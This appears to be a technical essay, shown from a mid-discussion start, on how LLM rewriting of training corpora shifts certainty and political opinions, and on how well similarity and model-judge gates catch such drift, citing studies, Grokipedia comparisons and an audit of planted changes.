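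A developer can avoid some of this accumulation by making every new version from the original text. Paraphrase augmentation can work this way, since ten rewordings of an article can each be made directly from that article. Where a method does require several rounds, a check should compare the latest version with the original. A check between consecutive versions might reasonably accept a change from "could be" to "may be present", and only a comparison with the original would show how far the wording had moved by the time it reached "are present".

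## Does rewriting shift the opinions and values a text expresses?

Rewriting can strengthen a claim by making it sound more certain, whichever side the claim supports. It can also introduce a directional bias by moving opinions toward one side of an issue more often than toward the other.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a bias on 13 contested topics. They studied tools that polish social media posts, but the task is much like rewriting training data. A model receives a text that a person wrote and an instruction to keep its meaning.

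### How far does a rewrite move an opinion?

The texts came from two public datasets that label each text as for or against its topic. One contains single sentences from websites, on topics such as gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The other contains Twitter posts, on topics such as feminism, atheism and Hillary Clinton. Nine models from five families turned the sentences into posts and improved the Twitter posts. A standing instruction told them to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The researchers used three wordings of each request and collected five rewrites for each.

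They then gave every source and rewrite an opinion score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the human texts on each side, which gave them one typical vector for "in favour" and one for "against". The score depends on which of the two a text is closer to:

score = exp(s₊/T) / (exp(s₊/T) + exp(s₋/T))

Here s₊ is the text's cosine similarity to the "in favour" vector, s₋ is its similarity to the "against" vector, and T is a constant that controls how sharply the score reacts to the difference. The researchers did this with five embedding models and averaged the results, giving the more accurate models more weight. If a source scores x and its rewrite scores y, the bias of that rewrite is

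β = y − x

The test used equal numbers of Twitter posts from each side of a topic, up to 200 per side. If a rewriter only made every post more emphatic, it would raise the scores of favourable posts and lower those of hostile ones, and with equal numbers the two effects would roughly cancel out. An average β well above or below zero therefore means that the rewriter favours a side.

The main analysis excludes rewrites that switched sides of the issue, on the grounds that few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. Even among the remaining rewrites, there was a directional bias on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts toward "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and toward "against" on atheism. The other models behaved similarly, except for a few combinations of model and topic with no statistically significant bias.

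In one of these same-side rewrites, the source is a wry post tagged #feminist, whose author guesses that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". In a Llama model's version, the author is "proud to stand up" for that world and "unapologetically beautiful". The score rises from 0.704 to 0.965. Both posts support feminism, but the rewrite replaces a complaint about how people treat feminists with a declaration of pride.

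### How often do rewrites change sides?

Tsirtsis and colleagues report the excluded rewrites separately. These are the percentages of rewrites that crossed to the other side, according to the opinion score, for Gemma 3 12B and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study:

| Topic | Gemma, against to in favour | Gemma, in favour to against | Luna, against to in favour | Luna, in favour to against |
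|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

At these rates, Gemma would turn a collection of 100 posts for feminism and 100 against into one with about 160 for and 40 against. Luna would leave about 118 for and 82 against, a much smaller but still visible tilt.

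Some of the reversals are obvious. One source text calls ice cracking in summer "SO ALARMING" and ends with #climatechangehoax, so the alarm is sarcastic. A Ministral model rewrote the alarm as sincere, added a mention of new research, and changed the hashtag to #ClimateAction. A Llama model turned a post calling abortion murder into one with the hashtag #ProChoice.

The score is sometimes wrong, though. It classified 87% of the human Twitter posts correctly, but only 82% of those about feminism, so some of the apparent reversals are probably errors. It can also change when the opinion doesn't. One source says that Jesus "became a slave to the cross that men could go free!" Gemma's version calls this a reminder of sacrifice and adds thanks for God's love, and the score on atheism falls from 0.165 to 0.052. The two versions are equally Christian, but the second contains more of the language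 typical of religious posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest repeating the work with human readers.

### Do rewriters follow their own opinions?

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether models shift texts toward their own views. They asked the models to write a statement about each topic and scored the statements in the same way as the rewrites. Across models and topics, a model's stated opinion had a moderate correlation of 0.41 with the bias of its rewrites, accounting for only about 17% of the variation in bias.

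Atheism is the clearest exception. The models wrote favourably about atheism when asked directly, but tended to shift other people's posts against it when rewriting them. A developer who chose a rewriter by asking it for its opinions would have expected the opposite bias.

The pattern might come as much from tone as from politics. Gemma's rewrites shifted posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a tendency towards upbeat language would explain better than party loyalty. The same tendency could explain the result on atheism. In the paper's examples, posts in favour of atheism mock or dispute religious belief, while posts against it give thanks or quote scripture. A model that tends to replace mockery with warmth would therefore shift posts towards the religious side, even if it had no bias about atheism itself. One of the three requests also asked for a "more engaging"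 post, which could encourage enthusiastic language. The study didn't separate tone from opinion, so this explanation is a guess.

The cause of a shift in opinions or values may not matter much for a training corpus. If one side of a debate mostly complains and the other mostly celebrates, a rewriter that tends to make prose more cheerful will favour the second side on every page it rewrites.

Deliberately giving a rewriting model a political viewpoint can shift the opinions in the text it rewrites. Tsirtsis and colleagues added a line to Gemma's instructions giving it a viewpoint, which they varied in steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The instructions always told Gemma to preserve voice and meaning. Even so, the bias in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed. Posts about Clinton and Trump shifted in opposite directions,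 as expected.

In the paper's mathematical model of a social network, the average opinion eventually shifts by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of edits.

### What do models do to a student's essay?

Any revision changes a text, so it helps to compare a model's revisions with a person's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it.

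The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked for five kinds of edit: a general improvement, minimal corrections, grammar only, completion of an unfinished essay, and expansion of its ideas. They then computed an embedding of every version and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions.

The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a part of the plot with no human essays. Completing and expanding the essays shifted them the most, but even minimal and grammar-only edits caused a large shift.

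After general edits by the models, the essays had 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, while the students typically changed their use of emotional words by less than 5%. The models' general edits also removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns, and even their minimal edits removed 31% to 56%. Removing "I" and "my" can make a personal view read like a general truth.

The most worrying example is a grammar edit. A student had concluded that America was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's corrected version reverses the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. It also drops "perhaps" and adds that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turns the student's doubt about whether the cars are worth having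 into a question of when to adopt them.

In that case, the model was also given the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence rather than grammar. But the comments can't explain the overall pattern, since the models changed the essays more when they didn't have them.

A general edit by GPT-5 mini makes a less obvious change, which a check on which side the essay takes would miss. The student lists arguments on both sides, including objections such as the learning curve and the losses to other industries, and then favours the cars. The rewrite keeps that verdict but reduces the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. It also calls continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", a recommendation the student never made.

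Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models often changed what an essay argued and made the collection more supportive of self-driving cars. Their examples show such changes, but the embedding plots can't show how many essays changed sides. Because the essays were all on one topic, we also can't tell whether the models favour new technology or just optimistic endings.

The same paper describes a separate experiment in which people wrote essays from scratch about whether money leads to happiness. It reports that having a model do much of the writing led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral, but this isn't evidence about rewriting a finished text.

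### Can the same kind of rewriting preserve meaning and shift it?

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about whether rewriting preserves meaning. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish several collections of human writing, including 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 research abstracts that predate ChatGPT. The cosine similarity between source and rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Four of the researchers also compared 20 of the stories with their rewrites and rated their similarity at 2.97 out of 3 on average.

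The researchers believe the rewriting did reduce variety of style. They scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures, such as the richness of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. According to their summary, the variance of these scores fell by 21% to 50%, but their detailed results are less uniform. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, and the fall for stories that Gemini rephrased was not statistically significant.

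One team used embeddings to argue that rewriting preserves meaning, and another used them to argue that it distorts meaning. Both results can be correct, because the teams used similar numbers to answer different questions.

Sourati and colleagues asked how close each rewrite was to its own source. Abdulhai and colleagues asked how far the rewrites had moved compared with human revisions, and whether they had moved in the same direction. A rewrite can move further from its source than a high similarity score suggests. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart. If every text in a collection moved that far in the same direction, each rewrite would look like a close match to its source, but the collection would have clearly shifted.

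The plots can make a shift look larger than it is because they show only the two directions in which the texts differ most. If models and people write in different styles, one of those directions may mostly reflect style. Embeddings also respond strongly to wording, so neither a high similarity nor a long arrow on a plot is enough to tell whether a rewrite kept the author's view.

The two teams also had different ideas of what a rewrite should keep. Sourati and colleagues' raters judged whether the two versions conveyed the same information, which a rewritten story can do in an entirely different voice. Abdulhai and colleagues count the author's voice and conclusion as part of an essay's meaning. The teams also used different kinds of text. One of the Reddit stories describes somebody tied to a chair, which gives a rewriter no side to take. An essay about whether to allow self-driving cars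 is mostly a judgement, so a rewrite has much more opportunity to change the opinion it expresses.

Sourati and colleagues' own later results complicate the claim that only style changes. They trained classifiers to predict the party of 710 members of the US Congress from their speeches, then applied them to rewritten speeches. The F1 score fell from 0.664 to 0.591, compared with 0.490 for guessing, and the classifiers labelled more of the speakers as Democrats, including many Republicans. Rewriting also made the speakers look older, and it made the writers of other texts look less empathetic and more concerned with morality.

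This doesn't prove that a Republican's arguments became Democratic ones, because the classifiers had learned from the wording of the original speeches, and a change of vocabulary could mislead them even if every position stayed the same. But a model trained on the rewrites also learns from their wording, so a consistent change in which party a speech sounds like could matter even when the argument is intact.

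Tsirtsis and colleagues' opinion score also uses embeddings, but it compares each text with examples from two opposing sides. That makes it better suited to finding directional bias than a single score for similarity to the source. Developers have to name the sides first, though, so they will miss bias in any dispute they didn't include.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

The studies of posts and essays treat a changed opinion as a fault because the writers had not asked for one. A developer might change opinions on purpose, and would then consider the change a correction, even if the original writer would call it a distortion.

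According to The Decoder, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in June 2025 that he planned to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then to retrain the model on the result, because models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". Business Today (2025) reports that Musk also blamed an ideological "mind virus" for the state of current models and asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect but true.

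Some errors are easy to agree on, such as a wrong date or a misspelled name. "Missing information" is much more open-ended, because every page leaves out far more than it includes, and choosing which omission to fix is an editorial judgement. An article about a politician can be accurate in every sentence and still read very differently depending on whether it includes an old scandal.

Musk described the procedure in more detail that September. Grok would work out what was true, partly true, false or missing in a source such as a Wikipedia page, and the same model would then rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025).

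A month later xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by Grok. It is the closest thing to a public sample of what the plan might produce, though xAI made it for readers rather than for training. It is unclear whether xAI has trained a model on a rewritten corpus.

### What did Grok change?

Some Grokipedia articles closely follow Wikipedia's, but the two encyclopedias differ more on controversial topics, where Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.82 on other topics. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), which covers US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, finds that the two tell largely the same story, with the same actors in much the same relationships. The main difference is that Grokipedia's evaluative language is more moralising and puts more stress on conflict. A check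 that compared only facts would miss much of this difference.

The political shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is less simple than Musk's critics might expect. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences.

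In the first round of comparisons, 89% of Republicans had a Grokipedia biography that leaned further right than their Wikipedia one. The figure was 53% for Democrats, whose average lean barely changed. Koch and Posztos also compared the biographies with the politicians' voting records in Congress. On both sites, articles about more conservative politicians lean further right, but the slope is about twice as steep on Grokipedia (0.437 compared with 0.210). Grokipedia moves biographies of the most liberal politicians further left and those of the most conservative further right, on top of a smaller general shift to the right.

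For example, Wikipedia has a sentence reporting that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban. Grokipedia's version opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. They found no sign of extra favorable treatment for 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money.

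The classifier can't reliably distinguish an article that endorses a politician's views from one that describes them at greater length. Grokipedia also draws on sources other than Wikipedia, so this isn't a clean comparison of a source with its rewrite. Still, the result shows that an average can hide shifts in individual texts, since the average for Democrats barely changed because some biographies had moved left and others right.

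### The case for correcting the sources, and the case against

Supporters of the plan can argue that leaving the text alone is also a political choice, because a faithful rewrite of a slanted source keeps the slant. Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025) explains that Musk has long accused Wikipedia of passing on the liberal views of established news organisations. There is some evidence of a slant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that Wikipedia is neutral on the whole but less so in its political articles. One line of that research found that both encyclopedias mostly frame contested subjects in left-leaning ways, Grokipedia slightly less so.

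A model can also read far more than a volunteer editor. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) still credits Grokipedia with finding obscure facts that Wikipedia could use.

Critics mostly accept that the sources contain errors, but they object to who corrects them and to how little anyone else can do about it. Ryan McGrady, who studies encyclopedias at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, said in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia* (2025) that controlling what gets written "is a way to gain or keep power". The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, complained to PolitiFact that Grokipedia filters volunteers' work through "opaque and unaccountable algorithms".

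In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes trying to get a false claim removed from a Grokipedia article about her work. She reported it to the chatbot, which took about two weeks to fix it. On Wikipedia, she could have presented her evidence to human editors and appealed. Errors in a training corpus would be even harder to get corrected, because the people it describes usually can't read it.

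In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions so that it would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorised, according to The Decoder.

Even an instruction that sounds neutral can favour a side. X has a feature in which Grok explains a post, and its published instructions include "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is slang for unafraid of unpopular opinions). Tsirtsis and colleagues ran these instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of the claims in Grok's explanations supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, most claims supported the post's position and only 4% opposed it. When the researchers removed the quoted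 line, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This was a small test on one topic, and Grok was adding context to posts, not rewriting them. But a developer could easily put a similar line in a rewriting prompt, believing that it only makes the output more truthful.

Musk's plan is unusual in its scale and openly political aims, but less controversial projects also leave such decisions to the rewriting model. For instance, Maini and colleagues' prompts for making web pages safer told the model to remove or rephrase anything "propaganda-like", and people with different politics rarely agree on what counts as propaganda.

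Checking facts will not always resolve a disagreement between sources. On gender transition, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald found that Grokipedia called the evidence for medical treatment "limited and of low quality", while Wikipedia's page said that scientific understanding of the subject had existed for decades. Both statements could be true, but they would leave a reader with different impressions. A rewriter could avoid choosing between them by keeping both claims and saying who makes each one. If a developer wants to overrule the sources, publishing the rule it applies and a sample of pages before and after rewriting would at least let outsiders see which opinions the developer treats as mistakes.

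## Do accept-or-reject gates catch the changes that matter?

Developers who want rewrites to keep their sources' claims and opinions usually rely on a gate to discard rewrites that change them. Gates can catch gibberish and direct contradictions, and a model judge with careful instructions can also catch many changes in how certain a claim sounds. But nobody seems to have tested how often gates catch rewrites that soften an accusation or shift a political opinion.

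### Three gates and how their developers tested them

Kimi K2's developers check each reworded passage but publish no results, so the better-documented gates come from research projects. The simplest gate sets a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite. *Data Augmentation for Text-based Person Retrieval Using Large Language Models* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2024) uses one in LLM-DA, a method for training software that finds photographs of people from written descriptions. A model rewords the captions in the training data, and LLM-DA discards any rewrite that falls below the minimum and has the model write another.

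The team chose the threshold by testing how well the trained software found the right person, and 0.6 worked best. Below 0.4, too many bad captions got through, and above 0.8, the rewrites were too similar to the originals to add much variety. On one dataset, adding the filter raised the share of searches with a correct top result from 64.8% to 65.7%. This gain is evidence that the filter helped the search software, but it doesn't show how often the filter wrongly accepted or rejected a caption.

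More than 90% of the rewrites scored above 0.6, so the filter mostly removed the worst failures, such as garbled characters or text in another language. It would catch few changes in meaning. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports a similarity of 0.9 between "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real". Scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable, but 0.9 is far above the 0.6 threshold, as were the scores of Frias's altered instructions.

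*OAT-Rephrase* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a model judge instead. It reworded questions and passages from five classification datasets to suit a memory-saving method of fine-tuning. GPT-4o compared each rewrite with its original and decided whether it kept the meaning and the logical role of the text in the example. If the rewrite failed on either count, the gate restored the original.

People labelled forty pairs of originals and rewrites to test this judge, which had to match at least 90% of their labels. When it fell short, the team added instructions and worked examples to its prompt and tested it again. This is a more direct test than LLM-DA's, but the final score is likely to be too high if it comes from the same forty pairs used to revise the prompt. Forty pairs is also a small sample, so a judge that gets 36 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 77% to 96%.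 And if 36 of the rewrites happened to be faithful, a judge that approved everything would pass.

The finished judge approved between 96.2% and 100% of the rewrites, depending on the dataset. Long and colleagues call this approval rate the rewriter's accuracy, but a rate that high can come from a lenient judge as easily as from a good rewriter.

A gate's effect also depends on what happens after it rejects a rewrite. Suppose every rewrite of a difficult sentence changes its meaning, and the gate rejects 90% of them. If a rejection restores the original, as in OAT-Rephrase, the original is kept 90% of the time. If the developer instead regenerates until a rewrite passes, the final sentence always has a changed meaning.

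Tan and colleagues use a judge during training to grade possible continuations of each opening passage. These can include the original, a rewrite and attempts by the model in training. To build a judge of quality, they had a large Llama model add errors or unsafe content to original continuations, then measured how often various models preferred the original. Across different kinds of text, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 45% and 56%, about the same as guessing, and a 70-billion-parameter version scored between 66% and 85%. The models tended to choose whichever continuation seemed more complete. Training the smaller model on such pairs raised its score above 90%.

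Planting errors is a good way to test a judge because the tester knows the right answer. But these errors were factual mistakes and unsafe material, so a high score is only weak evidence that the judge would notice when a rewrite drops a hedge.

A separate judge of factual accuracy receives the original continuation as its main reference. The team tried several versions of the judge's instructions on 200 passages. GPT-4o found definite falsehoods in 94% of the model-written continuations with the strictest version and in 44% with the most lenient. The researchers checked verdicts by hand and concluded that supplying the original helped, but they report no error rates against human labels. Judging without a reference looks risky. When GPT-4o had none, the strictest instructions led it to find definite falsehoods in 79 of the 200 original continuations, most of which people had written.

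Under the final instructions, the judge should check whether a text is true, rather than whether it is faithful to the original. It should allow any statement that general knowledge supports and ignore style. If people already knew that the policy in the earlier example worked, the judge could approve a change from "may reduce theft" to "will reduce theft".

### How much depends on the choice of judge?

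Two judges can give different pass rates for the same rewrites. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged that 244 of 250 paraphrased Twitter profiles kept their meaning, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 230. A developer using Gemini would therefore discard 20 profiles, and one using GPT-4.1 would discard 6. We can't tell from these counts alone which judge was more accurate.

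*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that giving judges a reference answer raised average agreement between pairs of judges, drawn from 11 models, from 76.6% to 81.4%. This is only indirect support for showing judges the source text, because they can agree and still be wrong.

Some gates are extremely strict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a paraphrase filter that accepts a pair only when a model judge is highly confident that the two texts are equivalent. The filter wrongly accepted two pairs, and about 92% of its acceptances were correct. But it wrongly rejected 316 true paraphrases and found only about 6.5% of them all. *Guarding the Meaning* justifies this strictness by arguing that bad pairs confuse a model in training, while lost pairs only make the dataset smaller. This reasoning holds only if the lost pairs resemble the accepted ones.

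### Eighty passages with one planted change

Kaliutau's audit of November 2026 is the most informative test of whether judges notice changed commitments. The audit uses 80 short passages that language models had written, each with one planted change that a faithful rewrite should not contain. Forty changes affect certainty, 29 affect frequency or quantity (such as "some streams" becoming "all streams"), and 11 affect precision.

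Each judge assessed the change under three conditions. In the first, the passage was identical to the source except for the planted change. In the second, the model Gemma 4 31B had reworded every other sentence but kept the altered sentence word for word. The third used the same rewrites and added a checklist to the judge's instructions. The judge had to check every factual claim, qualification and negation, as well as statements of possibility, frequency, scope and cause, and reject any text with an added or missing claim or a changed degree of certainty.

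Every altered passage should have failed. These are the numbers that each judge approved, out of the verdicts it completed:

| Judge | Planted change alone | Change inside a broader rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
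| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

All four judges approved far more of the changes when the surrounding prose was also reworded. Among passages with a verdict in both conditions, none went from approved with the isolated edit to rejected with the broader rewording. Since rewriters normally reword the whole passage, a developer who tests a gate only with isolated edits will probably overestimate how many of these changes it catches.

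Judges assessed two controls alongside each altered passage. They rejected every text that explicitly contradicted the source, and accepted 909 of 924 copies that differed only by an added heading. So the judges could do the basic task, and a test with only obvious cases would have made them look nearly perfect.

The judges probably overlooked the planted word in some cases among so many other differences, but in one case DeepSeek noticed it and still approved the rewrite. In the source, people "often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted change turns "often" into "always". DeepSeek rejected this change when it was the only one. It approved the broader rewrite, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that did not alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change of frequency.

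DeepSeek had detected the difference but classed it as unimportant. Kaliutau searched the judges' explanations for other possible examples. Both the old and the new word appeared in the explanations for 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals in the broader rewrites, 8 of DeepSeek's 60, 5 of GLM's 18 and none of Gemma's 61. These counts are only a rough guide, since an explanation might use the words for another reason, and the judges had to keep their explanations under 35 words. But they suggest that telling a judge what counts as a change can help even when it can already detect the difference.

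### How far can we trust the checklist result?

The audit used one rewriter, and one annotator curated the planted changes. Thirty-six of the 960 planned verdicts were missing, and only three of the eight comparisons met the standards for completeness and controls that Kaliutau had set in advance. Every difference would keep its direction even if all the missing verdicts had gone against it, so they can't explain the pattern.

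The rewrites are a bigger problem. A review of 24 found that 20 may also have changed the meaning in some way besides the planted change. In one, Gemma had also stated a tentative inference about galaxies as certain. The judges should have rejected such rewrites anyway, so the extra changes don't excuse the approvals. But in another rewrite, the sentence after the planted "always" gave an exception to it, which made approval easier to defend.

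These extra changes make the checklist's success harder to interpret, because a judge might have rejected a rewrite for one of them and still missed the planted change. A strict judge might also reject almost everything this rewriter produces. That would be right if the rewriter changes the meaning of most passages, but it would leave the developer with very few rewrites.

Nobody knows how often the checklist leads a judge to reject a faithful paraphrase, because the audit included no faithful paraphrases of whole passages. The closest evidence comes from the copies with an added heading. GLM rejected 4 of 78 of these without the checklist and 8 of 77 with it, while the other three judges accepted them all. Because a heading is an addition, it is debatable whether these rejections were mistakes.

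A calculation shows what the checklist could be worth. Suppose that a share d of all rewrites has drifted, that the gate approves a share a of those, and that it rejects a share r of the faithful ones. The share of drift among the accepted rewrites is then

drift left = d × a / (d × a + (1 − d) × (1 − r))

If 100 of 1,000 rewrites have drifted and the gate rejects 5% of the 900 faithful ones, 855 faithful rewrites get through. At DeepSeek's miss rate without the checklist (60 of 77), about 78 drifted rewrites get through too, so 8.4% of the accepted rewrites have drifted, barely below the original 10%. At its miss rate with the checklist (1 of 78), only about one drifted rewrite gets through, and the share falls to 0.15%.

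The second figure is uncertain. With one approval in 78, the true approval rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, which would leave about 0.8% drift. The 5% false-rejection rate is an assumption. If the checklist led the judge to reject 30% of faithful rewrites, the accepted text would still have only 0.2% drift, but the developer would lose 270 good rewrites instead of 45.

The calculation also assumes that all drift resembles the planted changes, which alter certainty, frequency or precision and have no moral content. Suppose half of the drifted rewrites instead soften accusations or shift blame, and DeepSeek with the checklist approves those as often as it approved planted changes without the checklist. About 4.4% of the accepted text would then have drifted, and nearly all of that drift would concern values.

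The checklist should cover some value-relevant changes. Replacing "critics say it treats the poor unfairly" with "critics have questions" drops a claim, so a careful judge could reject it. Moving the critics to the front of the sentence changes the emphasis without removing anything, and the checklist has no item for emphasis.

### Has anyone tested a gate on moral or political changes?

There seems to be no published test that plants changes of blame, moral judgement or political opinion in rewrites and counts how many a gate approves. The nearest is in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), whose training experiment required faithful paraphrases. The source sentences included some that were hostile to dolphins or eagles. Some of the paraphrases came from a model told to love the animal in question, which could have led it to soften the insults.

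Their strict gate kept only paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.95 for fidelity, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then had GPT-5-mini recheck the hostile sentences, with instructions to penalise reversed sentiment and softened language. It rejected 1.1% to 2.1% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. Among those from the animal-loving models, the researchers found seven cases of softened or reversed sentiment for dolphins (0.3% of accepted paraphrases) and two for eagles (0.1%).

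In one paraphrase that passed the first judge, "brutal predators" became "fierce hunters". In another, dolphins "competing violently" for mates became dolphins "passionately vying" for them. A third source text says that eagles rob productive species while doing little work themselves. Its paraphrase says that the productive species do little of the work, which shifts the blame from the eagles to the species they rob.

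The low rates are encouraging, but they include only the changes that a second model noticed, and no person checked the accepted paraphrases as a whole. Insults to animals are also easier to recognise than a slight bias in an article about taxation.

The gate may itself have introduced a bias against hostile sentences. When a model with no special instructions wrote the paraphrases, the first judge accepted about 87% of those of neutral sentences, but only 59% of those of hostile sentences about dolphins and 42% of those of hostile sentences about eagles. The second judge would have accepted between a third and a half of the hostile paraphrases that the first had rejected, compared with 8% to 9% of the neutral ones. Some of this disagreement arises because the two judges had different instructions for hostile sentences. Still, a corpus filtered this way would contain noticeably less hostility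 than its sources, even if every accepted paraphrase were perfect.

Developers could adapt existing judges for this purpose. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) uses a judge to compare a statistical report with a correct interpretation and decide separately whether a factual claim has changed and whether only the tone has. In *JANUS* (2026), a judge receives a fact and a sentence expressing it, and decides whether the wording favours an institution's goal, works against it or is neutral. Softening bad news counts as favouring the goal. To use this judge in a gate, a developer could give it a source and its rewrite and have it make the same decision for each side of a dispute.

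Separating fact from framing is useful because either can change without the other. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news articles were broadly accurate but less partisan than the articles. Pro-Republican articles received neutral summaries more often than anti-Republican ones did.

Instructions for such a judge are hard to write. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (2026) points out that a broad instruction leaves the judge to apply its own standard for what counts as an excuse or as legitimate context. A detailed list reduces that freedom, but the judge can then score only the features that somebody thought to include.

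Models also judge political text unreliably. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and three model judges placed 100 responses on a scale from left to right. The people's average ratings and the models' had a correlation of 0.63, so the models followed the general trend but often disagreed with people about individual responses. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that rewording a political statement without changing its meaning could shift a model's judgement of it. A gate that compared such judgements before and after rewriting would therefore reject some faithful paraphrases.

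### What does a limit on each rewrite miss?

Even a gate that measured opinions perfectly could miss a directional bias. Suppose a developer scores each source and its rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and rejects any rewrite whose score differs from the source's by more than 0.3. Suppose also that the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15.

With an unbiased rewriter, the average shift is zero, both limits are two standard deviations away, and the gate rejects 4.6% of the rewrites. If the average shift is instead 0.03 in favour, the upper limit is (0.3 − 0.03)/0.15 = 1.8 standard deviations from the average, and the lower limit is 2.2. About 3.6% of the rewrites then cross the upper limit and 1.4% cross the lower one, so the gate rejects 5.0%.

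The gate would reject about 20 of 400 rewrites instead of 18, a difference nobody would notice. The accepted rewrites still have an average shift of about 0.023, so roughly three-quarters of the bias remains. A limit of 0.1 would reduce the remaining bias to about 0.004 but reject half of all rewrites.

The individual shifts are too noisy to judge one at a time, but averaging them cancels most of the noise and reveals the bias. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.15/√400 = 0.0075. An average of 0.03 is therefore four standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

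Tsirtsis and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Most topics still showed a bias after they excluded every rewrite that changed sides. They estimated the average with a statistical model that accounts for several rewrites of the same post and for different wordings of the request. A developer needs to do something similar, because five rewrites each of 80 sources are not 400 independent pairs, and treating them as independent would make a chance result look convincing.

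A test on the whole corpus can also miss changes. Averaging removes random errors from the opinion scores, but not consistent ones, such as always scoring cheerful language as support. Comparing a sample of the scores with human ratings from each side would help reveal such an error. Shifts can also cancel out, as they did in Grokipedia's biographies of Democrats, so a developer should test each topic and each side separately. Smaller biases take more data to detect. Detecting an average shift of 0.01 as clearly as in the example would take 3,600 pairs.

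The test should cover both the text the gate accepts and everything the rewriter produces. Comparing acceptance rates for the two sides would also reveal a gate that removes more of one kind of opinion than another, as the one in Gisler and colleagues' experiment did. Neither check identifies which rewrites to discard, so if the average is off, the developer has to change the rewriter, its instructions or the mix of accepted texts.

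### Why is it risky to keep the best-scoring rewrite?

Some developers use a score to choose among rewrites as well as to reject bad ones. They might generate 16 versions of a page and keep the one with the highest score. This favours rewrites that the gate scores too highly, although it seems to make better use of the gate.

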